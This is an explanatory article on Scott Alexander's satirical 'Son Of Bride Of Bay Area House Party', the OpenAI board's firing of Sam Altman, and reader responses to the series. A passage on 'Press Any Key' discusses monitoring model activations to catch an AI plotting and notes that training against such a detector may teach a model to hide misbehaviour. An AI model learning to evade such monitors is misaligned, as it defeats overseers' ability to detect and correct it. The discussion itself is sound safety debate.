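# Scott Alexander's "Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party"

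## What is "Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party"?

"Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party" is a short comic story that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published in December 2023 in his Substack newsletter, Astral Codex Ten (ACX). It is the fifth in a series that had grown to ten stories by August 2026. In each one, an unnamed "you" attends a party in the San Francisco Bay Area and listens to other guests explain their startups, theories and causes. The schemes are absurd, but the guests have usually worked out the details and have an answer ready for the obvious objection.

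The story opens three weeks after the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Everyone wants to talk about it. An Uber driver, a policeman writing a ticket and an armed robber all ask the narrator about the firing, and the narrator goes to a party to escape the subject. Altman was fired on 17 November 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR 2023), which would put the opening at about 8 December. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast, which carries readings of Alexander's posts, dates its 14-minute reading of the story to 18 December, the same day as readings of two other posts. This suggests the podcast had a backlog, so Alexander probably published the story some days earlier.

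The title comes from horror films. Universal Pictures followed *Frankenstein* (1931) with *Bride of Frankenstein* (1935) and *Son of Frankenstein* (1939), and "Bride of" and "Son of" have been stock names for sequels ever since. Alexander called his fourth story "Bride Of Bay Area House Party" and added "Son Of" to that title for the fifth. His earlier titles were a milder version of the same joke, beginning with "Every", then "Another", then "Even More".

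### Scott Alexander and the circles he mocks

Before ACX, Alexander wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He writes about psychiatry, drawing on his experience with patients, and about forecasting, politics and AI. He also reviews books. His 2022 reader survey had 7,341 respondents (The Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2023), and the full readership must be much larger, since most newsletter readers skip surveys. Many readers work in technology or in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

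Alexander belongs to the society he makes fun of. In posts indexed on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Bay Area* page, he mentions living in the region and thanks about 125 people for coming to a readers' meetup in Berkeley. He also places Leverage Research, a nonprofit that an essay had accused of being a harmful cult, "at the edges of my social circle". Leverage also appears in the tenth party story, where a guest seeking enlightenment has avoided it because he thought it was a hedge fund.

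Alexander also gives out money through ACX Grants, a programme that funds projects he and his evaluators find promising. His call for applications is another of the readings that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast dates to 18 December. When he announced the winners early in 2024, he wrote that he had been unable to evaluate several proposals on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and suggested that those applicants try OpenAI's fund for such research. The programme brings him real proposals from strangers with bold plans and no budget, like the usual guests at his fictional parties. The third reading from that day was a post on Lantern Bioworks, a startup that wants to end tooth decay by infecting people's mouths with a genetically modified bacterium, a pitch that would fit in the series. Alexander disclosed that the firm was "mostly rationalists" and included friends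 of his.

Alexander takes sides on AI policy, so his party stories are satire by a participant with friends and opponents in the scene. In 2024 he wrote "SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story", about a California bill to regulate AI, and the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Events* index quotes him on his personal connection to part of the bill's history. The 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* lists a photo-essay on a protest for pausing AI development and a post called "Every Debate On Pausing AI".

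### Rationalists, effective altruists and e/acc

Rationalists are the community around ACX and the web forum LessWrong. They try to reason better by noticing their own biases and assigning probabilities to their beliefs, and they worried about AI long before most people did. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its members have backed causes ranging from malaria prevention to AI safety, and many are also rationalists.

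By contrast, supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism (EA). The movement is loosely defined. In the discussion transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist" but was not sure that he qualified as a full effective accelerationist. Another speaker thought the idea had spread so quickly because it named something many people already believed. At the movement's extreme, an e/acc website professed "no affinity for biological humans". Alexander quoted that line in a January 2024 post on whether the future should be human. He wrote that he had at first seen an unbridgeable gap in values between e/acc and EA, but that he could imagine futures that would put him on either side.

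People who disagree this much still meet often, because the AI industry is small and its workers live close together. The economics newsletter Noahpinion describes a compact neighbourhood where AI workers share "hacker houses", work in the same spaces and drink in the same bars. They also start companies together, tell each other about jobs and invest in each other's companies. The newsletter's writer had spent the previous evening at a costume party in a group house with a room called the "Church of GPT". Someone who fears advanced AI and someone who wants it sooner may well apply to the same laboratory or pitch the same investor, and then meet at the same party.

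Alexander turns this crowding into a rule in his second story, where every house party must have an AI Circle, an Effective Altruism Nexus and an Urbanist Coven, the last for people who campaign about housing and city planning. In the fourth, by contrast, the narrator has to choose between separate parties for housing activists, investors, e/acc supporters and cryptocurrency traders, and settles on one for Progress Studies, a movement that investigates what makes technology and living standards advance.

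### The ten stories

1. *Every Bay Area House Party* (2022). One guest sells insurance against war and against peace, and another studies the threat from steppe nomads.
2. *Another Bay Area House Party* (autumn 2022). The narrator flees from urbanists who want to ban windows into a group of effective altruists.
3. *Even More Bay Area House Party* (January 2023). An activist keeps billionaires from gaining more power by inviting them to endless conferences.
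4. *Bride Of Bay Area House Party* (2023). A device at the Progress Studies party announces at short intervals whose ancestral land the guests are standing on.
5. "Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party" (December 2023). The narrator tries to get away from talk of Altman's firing.
6. "Ye Olde Bay Area House Party" (April 2024). A founder who meant to dig tunnels with giant ground sloths thinks about recruiting Hamas's diggers instead.
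7. *Press Any Key For Bay Area House Party* (summer 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, roams San Francisco begging for AI staff and computer chips.
8. *Sources Say Bay Area House Party* (by early October 2025). Men get dates with journalists by claiming to know the far-right blogger Curtis Yarvin.
9. "SOTA On Bay Area House Party" (13 January 2026). AI models throw the parties, as a test of their abilities.
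10. *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party* (by mid-August 2026). A recruiter specialises in people whose names appear in the Epstein files.

Some of these dates are exact and others rest on clues. *Another* came out before Alexander's post on the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and one of its jokes depends on a California law that was new that autumn. A guest in *Bride* says a conversation from *Even More* happened "back in January". The 2024 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* lists *Ye Olde* between two of the blog's weekly open threads, in the week of 15 April. *Press Any Key* includes a joke about Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Sources Say Bay Area House Party* (2025) came out on 5 October, so the post appeared no later than that. The 13 January date for *SOTA On* comes from the Astral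 Codex Ten scene wiki's *Andreessen Horowitz* entry.

Alexander wrote the first six stories in the series over about two years, stopped for more than a year, and then wrote four more in about a year.

### The frame

Most of the stories start with a narrator who does not want to be at the party. The narrator works at Google, is bad at flirting, finds the music too loud and forgets names. In *Another*, the Devil overcomes this reluctance with a stick marked "FOMO" (fear of missing out). In *Even More*, the narrator goes in the hope of finding a partner and a few close friends and then never leaving the house again. "Son Of Bride" has the most topical motive of the set, because the narrator goes to escape a news story about AI. A Bay Area party is a poor place to do that, since people who work on AI spend their evenings at such parties.

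The pattern starts with the second story. The first, *Every*, gives no motive and begins with the narrator walking in. *Sources Say* also starts inside the party, with the narrator surprised to find women there.

After the narrator arrives at the party, the form hardly varies from story to story. The narrator asks a guest what they are working on, the guest explains, the narrator objects, and the guest has already thought of the objection. Then the narrator wanders off, or somebody interrupts, and the next vignette begins. There is little other plot, so Alexander can include whatever the Bay Area is discussing that month. Returning guests connect the stories. Bob and Ramchandra, who work in finance, have a new venture nearly every time, and a caterer named John moves from restaurants to aerospace to wheelchairs. The endings often return to an idea from earlier in the evening. In *Even More*,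 for example, the narrator leaves with a plan to get rich by combining two of the schemes discussed at the party.

### How much of it is about AI

*Every* has almost nothing about AI. Its guests talk about finance, Buddhism, catering and Twitter. Its one joke about AI is that the party's music seems to have learned to defend itself against anyone who wants to turn it down. The narrator then regrets that people did not listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the first to warn that AI might destroy humanity.

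In *Another*, which also predates the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a founder uses large language models to manufacture myths for corporate clients, and people in OpenAI T-shirts debate what will be left for humans to do. But they are one group among several at the party. The AI Circle returns in *Even More*, now wearing Anthropic shirts and planning how to make AI systems permanently happy, and the narrator greets it with some affection as a thing that never changes. *Bride* leaves out the circle and has only a passing line about e/acc parties.

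"Son Of Bride" is the first story in which AI news is the reason for going out. AI is no longer a side topic, and it comes up even with the policeman and the robber, who have no professional interest in it. Alexander did not keep this focus on AI in later stories. "Ye Olde" includes a dispute over techno-optimism, the belief that new technology reliably makes life better, which one commenter on Astral Codex Ten found "way too real", but its best-remembered guest is the man with the sloths. "Sources Say", a year and a half later, is about journalists and dating and barely mentions AI.

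The other three late stories depend on it. In "Press Any Key", Zuckerberg has paid the guests to go home and label data, redirected the food to Meta's headquarters and had the sound system taken apart in a search for chips. The only people left are a few effective altruists who refuse to work for a company that makes AI more capable. "SOTA On" takes its name from machine-learning jargon for "state of the art". The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) reproduces its opening, in which San Franciscans are partying because an AI model has mastered the previous benchmark, a standard test of ability, and the new one asks models to throw a house party. The better models don't invite the narrator, but an obscure one does, and it has put out rubbing alcohol for drinks.

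A sign on the front door of *The Foothills* says the building holds no benchmark answer keys. Inside, one guest researches AI consciousness for a pornography site, and another has learned to talk like a chatbot because people seem to like it. At the end, someone near a phone says that the recruiter has an answer key, and the lights in the house go out.

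## What do the jokes about Sam Altman's firing refer to?

In Alexander's opening, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast reproduces, several people ask the narrator about the firing. An Uber driver on the way to the airport asks, "What did Ilya see?" People on the street ask the narrator, who is walking a dog, what Altman wasn't "consistently candid" about. A policeman writing a ticket asks what Adam D'Angelo's angle was. Finally, a robber ransacking the narrator's apartment at gunpoint asks whether the Microsoft move was just a bluff.

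People who followed the AI industry really were asking these questions, and Alexander hardly alters them. The joke is that increasingly unlikely people ask them. A driver might bring up the news to pass the time, but strangers on the street have less reason to, the policeman is busy with something else, and a robber has good reason not to chat at all. The questions also get more specialised. The driver only needs to know that there is someone called Ilya, while the robber must have thought about Microsoft's negotiating position. Nobody explains the names, as if the whole Bay Area had spent three weeks reading the same posts.

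### The crisis, day by day

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive without asking the investors. Three of the board's six members that November worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman had lost support when three other directors, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, left earlier in the year. When Sutskever sided with the outsiders, they had four of the six votes.

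- 17 November 2023: The board fires Altman and removes Brockman as a director, and Brockman resigns as president. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gets about one minute's warning, according to *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend*, an account by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.
- 18–19 November: Altman negotiates to come back. The directors also briefly discuss a merger with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which Sutskever later testifies was Toner's idea and Toner denies. The talks with Altman fail, and the board appoints a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch.
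- 20 November: Microsoft announces that it is hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Hundreds of OpenAI employees, and eventually more than 700 out of about 770, sign a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs it too, and says publicly that he regrets his part in the firing.
- Late on 21 November: OpenAI announces that Altman will return. The new board consists of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo.
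- March 2024: An outside review of the affair ends, and Altman rejoins the board along with three new directors.

### Why people were still asking in December

The board gave a single sentence about candour as its public reason for the firing, and then offered almost no detail. Toner explained some of this silence in 2024. By her account, which Mowshowitz went through in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, the directors had discussed removing Altman for weeks. They thought he would fight them if he got any hint of it, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Mowshowitz did not find this a sufficient excuse, because he thought they could have used those weeks to prepare clear statements and to get the executives who were complaining about Altman to do so on the record.

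*Time* reported in December 2023 that the board had foreseen pressure from investors and the press but had misjudged how employees would react, partly because senior staff had complained to it about Altman. Sutskever later testified that the plotters "did not expect the employees to feel strongly either way". Alexander quoted this testimony in December 2025, in a passage that the Scene Wiki's *People* index preserves.

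Altman also said little about the firing after he returned. PC Gamer covered one of his early interviews under the headline *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions*. Because neither side explained itself, outsiders were left to guess.

Some of them bet on their guesses. In the first week of December, Alexander wrote about a prediction market on why Altman had been fired, one of those collected in the Scene Wiki's *Altman* entry. Traders on the site Manifold had put 1.7 million units of play money into it. The graph of their changing opinions was so chaotic that people shared it as a joke about OpenAI. Alexander wrote that the situation might well have been crazy, but that the graph mostly showed how hard it is to design a market for a "why" question. Traders need an outcome that somebody can check, and motives can rarely be checked. The driver, the policeman and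 the others also ask "why" questions, so Alexander had been thinking about this kind of speculation shortly before he made fun of it.

### What did Ilya see?

Four directors voted to fire Altman, and Sutskever's vote was the surprising one. He had co-founded OpenAI and was its best-known scientist. In July 2023 the company had put him on Superalignment, a project on how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Given this background, people reasoned that he might have suddenly turned on Altman because he had seen something frightening in the laboratory.

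Altman had accidentally encouraged this theory. The day before the firing, he told a conference audience that he had recently been present for another major advance. Reuters then reported that researchers had written to the board about a possible breakthrough called Q*, a system that could solve some school mathematics problems. "What did Ilya see?" became a catchphrase, which treated Sutskever as a kind of prophet who had seen the future and been shaken by it. Alexander took that idea further in 2025, in a mock interpretation of the Book of Revelation that cast Sutskever as one of the two witnesses who announce the Messiah, partly because Ilya is the Russian form of Elijah.

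A more mundane explanation had been published by the time the party story appeared. Gwern (2023), in *November 2023 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO*, summarised reporting that Altman had tried to remove a director, Toner, and gain a majority on the board. Altman's stated reason was a paper Toner had co-written, which compared OpenAI's conduct on safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. But other OpenAI executives told Sutskever that the real aim was to make the company more independent of effective altruism, a movement critics associated with Toner. Reporters also found that Altman had given directors misleading accounts of their colleagues' views on removing her. A commenter on *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend* described the board as a powder keg that went off once the directors had proof of this.

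Later evidence supports the mundane explanation. Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit. In a deposition for the case in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before it happened. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of its evidence was screenshots, mostly from Murati, so as far as anyone can tell, what Ilya saw was largely other people's messages.

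Q* did exist. Reuters later linked it to the "reasoning" models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. But nobody has produced good evidence that it caused the firing.

Alexander and the prediction markets did worse at predicting what Sutskever would do. On 5 December 2023, Alexander noted that traders expected Sutskever to stay at OpenAI. He left in May 2024, after six months of near-total public silence, and founded Safe Superintelligence.

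### What wasn't he consistently candid about?

The passers-by are quoting the board's announcement, which said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. This is a serious accusation worded like a staff appraisal, and it doesn't say what he misled them about, which is what the passers-by want to know.

In December 2023, the attempt to remove Toner was the best explanation available for the firing. Another popular theory was that it came from a disagreement over how fast to sell the technology. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought this theory was strongly supported by the reporting of the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who had described a company divided between people who wanted to get products to market and people who wanted more safety research and slower progress. Gwern's summary also included a report that Altman had lost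 the presidency of Y Combinator, a startup investment programme, over a "self-serving approach". Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham later denied firing him and said he had asked Altman to choose between that job and OpenAI.

Toner gave more examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Toner was a party to the dispute, and the executives who had supplied some of the complaints were by then trying to take them back, but her examples are specific and fit the board's original wording well.

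An outside review by WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, had reached a milder conclusion two months earlier. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the review found that the old board fired Altman because their relationship had broken down and it no longer trusted him, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. In *OpenAI The Board Expands*, Mowshowitz summed this up as a finding of "no wrongdoing anywhere". The review is evidence against the theory that a fight over commercialisation directly caused the firing. It is much weaker evidence that Altman was innocent of the original charge, because boards usually have a reason when they stop trusting a chief executive.

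Altman's critics found more to object to in 2024. Alexander reported in May that members of OpenAI's safety team had resigned, one of whom described trust in Altman "collapsing bit by bit". Altman had apparently promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power and delivered only a fraction of that. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known, and Piper then found his signature on the documents.

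Alexander had some reason to be kind to Altman. When *The New York Times* published Alexander's real name against his wishes, its article quoted Altman and Piper in his defence, and he wrote that he remained grateful to both. He was still hard on Altman. In April 2025, after a new book had told most of the inside story, he announced that the real reason for the firing was that Altman "wasn't consistently candid", and added, "Not sure what I expected." The board had given that reason in its first statement, which the passers-by in the story had been quoting.

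### What was Adam D'Angelo's angle?

Observers looked for D'Angelo's angle, or hidden interest, because he seemed out of place among the board members who fired Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were each known to worry about AI safety or had ties to people who did. D'Angelo was a Silicon Valley executive and former chief technology officer of Facebook, and one would expect someone like that to side with a successful founder.

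The most cynical theory was that D'Angelo wanted to protect Poe, a Quora product that lets people use and build chatbots. Eleven days before the firing, OpenAI had announced that customers could make custom versions of ChatGPT, which threatened part of Poe's business. Others looked for a link to effective altruism. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's biggest donors, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. A third possibility was that D'Angelo meant what he had told *Forbes* that January, in a remark included in Mowshowitz's account of the weekend. He said he didn't expect OpenAI to ever become one of the five biggest technology companies, and hoped it could do more good than it would by becoming one.

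The later evidence does not settle the matter. D'Angelo has said little in public, and the leaks and court papers have mostly been about Sutskever, Murati and Altman. The Poe theory is weakened by the fact that D'Angelo was the one member of the old board whom Altman's side accepted on the new one. He stayed to represent the views of the previous directors, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sam Altman*. Altman's supporters seem unlikely to have agreed to this if they thought he had tried to wreck the company to help a rival chatbot service. Alexander himself was unsure about D'Angelo in early 2025, when he wrote that Altman had got rid of every independent director "except possibly Adam D'Angelo?"

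### Was the Microsoft move just a bluff?

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on its board. It announced that it was hiring Altman, and in their letter to the directors, OpenAI's staff cited Microsoft's assurance that there would be jobs for all of them. The board risked being left in control of a company with almost no employees.

The people involved apparently did not want to carry out the threat. The Verge's podcast episode *Chaos at OpenAI* (20 November 2023) lists, as further reading, one article reporting that Microsoft had hired Altman and another reporting that he was still trying to return to OpenAI. *Business Insider* reported in December that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft. They also stood to lose money, since OpenAI had been about to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Microsoft would have had to pay and manage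 hundreds of new researchers while its investment in OpenAI collapsed.

The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft may still have been real, even if they didn't want to go. Microsoft had the money, the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and the employees were angry enough to sign the letter within hours. The board gave way less than two days after Microsoft's announcement, so nobody learned how many employees would have left. Microsoft afterwards received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

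Of the four questions, this one suits its speaker best, because a robber with a gun also depends on people choosing not to test whether he is bluffing.

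## Whom does the narrator meet, and how do the jokes work?

The opening of "Son Of Bride", which Play Podcasts reproduces, ends with the narrator setting off for the party "against your better judgment". Two earlier stories, *Every* and *Bride*, show how such an evening tends to go, and the guests and jokes below come from them, not from "Son Of Bride".

### War insurance

Near the start of *Every*, on Astral Codex Ten, the narrator runs into Bob, who has left Google to found a company that pays out if there is a war. The premise is sensible, because a war can ruin the owner of a tourist attraction, and businesses buy insurance against that kind of loss.

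The narrator asks whether insuring against war is "massively correlated risk". An ordinary insurer can cover thousands of houses because few burn down in any one year, but a war would hit all of Bob's customers at once. Bob answers that he sells the same amount of peace insurance to military contractors, who lose business when there is no war. Suppose he sells $100 million of each kind and collects $110 million in total premiums. He then pays out $100 million whether or not war comes, and keeps $10 million. Bookmakers do much the same when they balance the bets on a match.

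So far the reasoning holds up, and the narrator calls it a neat idea. Then Bob mentions that Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, has just bought a ten-billion-dollar policy. Bob's calculations only work if his customers can't decide whether there will be a war, and Khamenei could start one to collect. This is a more extreme form of what economists call moral hazard, in which people with insurance may take less care to avoid a loss.

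The narrator asks which version Khamenei bought, and Bob says he can't tell him because of a confidentiality agreement. Bob treats what may be advance notice of a war as a matter of client privacy. Khamenei may instead have bought the peace version, in which case Bob is paying him to avoid war.

The narrator raises a good objection, and Bob answers it so competently that readers can easily miss a worse problem, which neither character has yet mentioned, until Bob names his customer.

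### The antisubscription

*Bride*, also on Astral Codex Ten, includes a scheme with a similar symmetry. Ramchandra's company used to deal in "antistocks", and Substack has bought it to launch the antisubscription. He reasonably observes that in politics, people often hate the other side more than they like their own. Readers probably feel the same about writers, but Substack only makes money from the ones they like. An antisubscription costs the same as a subscription and cancels out one supporter, so a writer with 10,000 subscribers and 4,000 antisubscribers gets paid for 6,000.

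If each costs $10 a month, a fan and an enemy together pay $20, and the writer gets none of it. The narrator says this seems exploitative. Ramchandra replies that it is the "ultimate defense of free speech", because no company would ban a hated writer who brings in so much money. His point about bans is true, but the writer could still have no income.

Ramchandra's plan works as he designed it, unlike Bob's, which goes wrong because of one customer. The problem with Ramchandra's plan is who gets the money. When the narrator objects, Ramchandra mostly changes the subject to a principle that Substack's users care about. Alexander was also making fun of Substack, which handled his own subscriptions.

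### Who gets mocked

Startup culture gets the most space in both stories. About half the conversations in *Every* are business pitches, including a cryptocurrency that people mine by praising it on Twitter and a service that supplies extra guests for parties. The share is even higher in *Bride*. One founder wants to make a dating show that nobody will watch, arguing that a 10% chance of a lasting relationship would be a good record for a matchmaker.

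*Every* has one full vignette about effective altruism. Sara studies "sn-risks", the danger from steppe nomads. She lists invasions from the Huns onward, works out that a great one comes every two or three hundred years, and concludes that the next is more than 50 years overdue. Past frequency is a sound starting point for estimating a disaster's risk, but invasions don't happen at regular intervals, and a long gap may mean that the danger has passed. When the narrator brings up modern technology, Sara agrees enthusiastically, saying that modern logistics can deliver horse feed anywhere, so the next horde could go further than any before it.

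The same story has a long scene about rationalist habits. A woman uses a thought experiment about consciousness and parallel universes to argue for reincarnation, then explains that she doesn't believe in the parallel universes. The only joke about AI safety is the one about the music. *Bride* has no vignette about AI safety or effective altruism, and spends more time on the politics of inclusion and housing. An urbanist in *Bride* proposes keeping older houses valuable by making new homes so ugly that rich people won't want them, and the mayor tells him that America has been doing this for 75 years.

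### Jokes for insiders

Anyone who knows who Khamenei was can follow the war insurance joke. "Sn-risks" is harder because it plays on "x-risks" and "s-risks", effective altruists' shorthand for threats to humanity's survival and risks of vast suffering. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist known for backing unconventional young people, turns out to have funded Sara, a philosopher who lies on beaches to learn what pilot whales know, and several others. Readers who have never heard of him will still see the pattern by the third time.

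In *Bride*, guests keep explaining their failures as a "zero-interest-rate phenomenon". When interest rates were near zero, investors funded risky startups more readily, and many of those companies struggled once rates rose. The caterer says the same of his restaurant, which served food from alternate histories.

The most obscure passage is a story about a curse, and its jokes depend on knowing about "Lindyman", the nickname of the writer Paul Skallas. The nickname comes from the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Nassim Taleb popularised the idea and also coined "antifragile" for things that benefit from shocks. In Ramchandra's version, Skallas got the title by killing Taleb, who was too antifragile to die.

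### How the evenings end

*Every* ends with a guest who fills parties by falsely promising that Elon Musk will be there. She wants to turn the trick into an app, and suggests Thiel as another possible bait. The narrator says Thiel can't be the bait because he is funding the app, and she is shocked that anyone has found out.

In *Bride*, a caterer plans to serve ordinary food with menus that describe it as if to the Emperor Nero. The narrator challenges him to describe a fried egg this way, and the caterer tells of a bird from the jungles of Burma, kept in an iron cage until it produces a round white stone with golden liquid inside. The narrator tries to invest, but Thiel has already funded the whole round. The narrator leaves at the end of the night wondering whether anywhere that serves fried eggs is still open.

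## How did readers respond?

Most people who comment on the series love it. The comments below are about other stories in the series, not "Son Of Bride", and nearly all come from ACX. Praise there is weak evidence of what other readers would think, because people who dislike this kind of humour have little reason to finish a story or comment on it. Outside ACX, a member of the Scanalyst forum, in *Scott Alexander—“Every Bay Area House Party”*, recommended the first story as "hilarious".

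Some commenters called "Ye Olde" the best story yet, and some later said the same of "SOTA On". A reader of "Press Any Key" had thought the series was getting "played out" but changed their mind. Another said they would pay for the party stories even if everything else on the blog were free.

Commenters mostly quote single lines back to Alexander. In "Ye Olde", they liked the question of whether sloths are halal, and the slogan "Science that replicates" for the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory that some people suspect of starting the Covid pandemic. In "SOTA On", at least half a dozen picked out a fictional book called *Regardless Of Whether Or Not Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title parodies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. One reader thought the joke might have eased their anxiety about AI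 more than anything else they had read lately.

Commenters spent most of the thread extending a joke from "SOTA On," in which a guest has replaced her employees with 74 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and herself with another copy that fires the bad ones. They reported that their own Claude Code had enjoyed the story, and advised each other to have Claude Code earn the money for a move to San Francisco. One posted a reply from Claude Opus 4.5, which noted that all the AI models in the story had thrown their parties by calling Claude, so on that reading the test measured how quickly a model resorted to subcontracting.

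### Who gets the references

Many readers miss some of the jokes and don't mind. A commenter on "Press Any Key" said they understood half the references "at best" but still laughed. "SOTA On" seems to have been harder. One regular reader said it was the first story in the series with several jokes they'd had to google, and others listed the terms that had puzzled them. These included retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug, and the "Ralph Wiggum loop", a way of running a coding agent on the same task repeatedly. Someone suggested the series needed an explanatory website like the one for the webcomic *xkcd*.

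The phrase "dangerously-skip-parmesan" delighted some readers, but at least one didn't understand it. It is a pun on "dangerously-skip-permissions", a real setting that makes Claude Code ask for approval less often. A commenter guessed that Alexander had thought of the pun first and worked backwards.

Some readers who get the jokes live far from San Francisco. A stay-at-home mother in "extreme flyover country" wrote that her friends had never heard of any of this, and wondered why she had. A man who works from home in Appalachia tried to count the layers of context he would need to explain one pun to anyone he knew. People evidently pick up the references by reading the same blogs and social media as the guests. One reader of "Sources Say" called it a "love letter to the terminally online".

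Readers also find references that Alexander didn't intend. One admired the chart in "SOTA On" for putting the logo of Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, on a model made by Musk's xAI. Alexander replied that an AI had drawn the chart and he hadn't noticed the mistake. Readers suggested three sources for the scheme in "Sources Say" to disguise murder as witchcraft. One thought of an Agatha Christie novel and another of a thriller about a pest-control business. A third pointed to an article in the online magazine *Jezebel*, whose writer had paid witches on the shopping site Etsy to curse the activist Charlie Kirk shortly before his assassination. The third suggestion fits best, since the story apparently mentions a high-profile case involving an online magazine.

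### Improving the startups

Some readers responded to the guests' schemes with objections and suggested improvements. After "Ye Olde", one proposed saving the sloth business by cloning mammoths and opening a park. Another checked the finances of Landulgence, a fictional company whose rate is ten cents per square foot a year. That is $4,356 an acre, about nine times the $486 that irrigated cropland in California rented for in 2023. The commenter miscalculated it as $435.60, slightly less than the farmland rent.

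One reader of *Another*, which features a myth-making founder, was "unironically trying to do the myth thing", starting with Slavic fairy tales because somebody had already reduced their plots to a general script. Others worried that myth generators in fiction always end up with King Arthur and Ragnarok. In the same thread, a commenter quoted the California law on rap lyrics behind one of the jokes and cited six academic studies in its defence. The commenter explained that the law makes judges weigh how much the lyrics prove against the danger of prejudicing a jury, but doesn't ban them as evidence.

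The same readers argued about why people pay a barista several times what a machine-made cappuccino costs. One answer was that customers enjoy watching somebody work for them. If so, that is bad news for writers and artists. They usually deliver only a finished product, so a computer could replace them without anyone being able to tell. Others thought the barista made better coffee, and explained how to steam milk.

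The most technical discussion followed "Press Any Key". A guest explains that you can prompt an AI in many different ways to think about misbehaviour, see which parts of its network are active each time, and monitor those parts to catch it plotting. A reader asked whether this referred to "representation engineering", a real line of research. Alexander said he had been thinking of a paper he had once written about, and that he didn't know why people didn't use the method more.

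Another commenter offered a reason. If developers train a model not to set off the detector, it may learn to hide the signs of bad behaviour and carry on behaving badly, which would ruin a useful detector. The commenter cited Mowshowitz's name for this kind of training, "the most forbidden technique". Someone then asked why developers couldn't skip the training and strengthen the signal for honesty in every answer. The objection was that each artificial neuron has several unrelated functions, so changing the ones involved in honesty could have side effects.

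### Complaints

Some readers disliked the posts. One comment on "Ye Olde" read, in full, "I wish this was funny". A reader called "SOTA On" the worst in the series "by far", and another agreed that it was too glib and depressing. The most specific criticism concerned its AI-generated menus. The commenter had followed AI cookery since 2015, when IBM's Chef Watson suggested a "Party Pear Sandwich" with 22 slices of bread and no pears, and thought a modern system would make stranger, less childish mistakes. The point about realism is reasonable, although simple mistakes are easier to laugh at.

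In "Press Any Key", one guest worries about what will happen when Elon Musk's many children grow up, and a reader who considers Musk a sociopath found this too plausible to be funny. Other readers noticed that the stories were getting darker. One defended the change, arguing that satire had to get darker "just to keep up" because Musk's chatbot Grok had recently been identifying with Hitler. A commenter on "Sources Say" suggested that Alexander was too immersed in internet culture, and someone asked where else he was supposed to get material.

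Alexander should perhaps worry more that the people he satirises enjoy it. In "SOTA On", a guest checks that Andy Masley isn't nearby before complaining about data centres' water use. Masley is a writer known for arguing that they use much less than people think. According to a commenter, he said on Substack that he was delighted to be in the story. Appearing at one of these parties suggests that you matter in the scene, and Alexander usually makes his guests clever even when they are wrong, so the mockery can be a compliment.

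Some people recognised themselves with less pleasure. A founder of an AI startup in San Francisco wrote that the line between satire and reality was "truly thin". A reader of "Ye Olde" said the stories were becoming "more and more painful" but asked for more. Some outsiders read the stories as a warning. "Sources Say" made one reader grateful to live in a small town. After "SOTA On", another called Alexander the best chronicler of the tech community's "social decline".

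### A party about the parties

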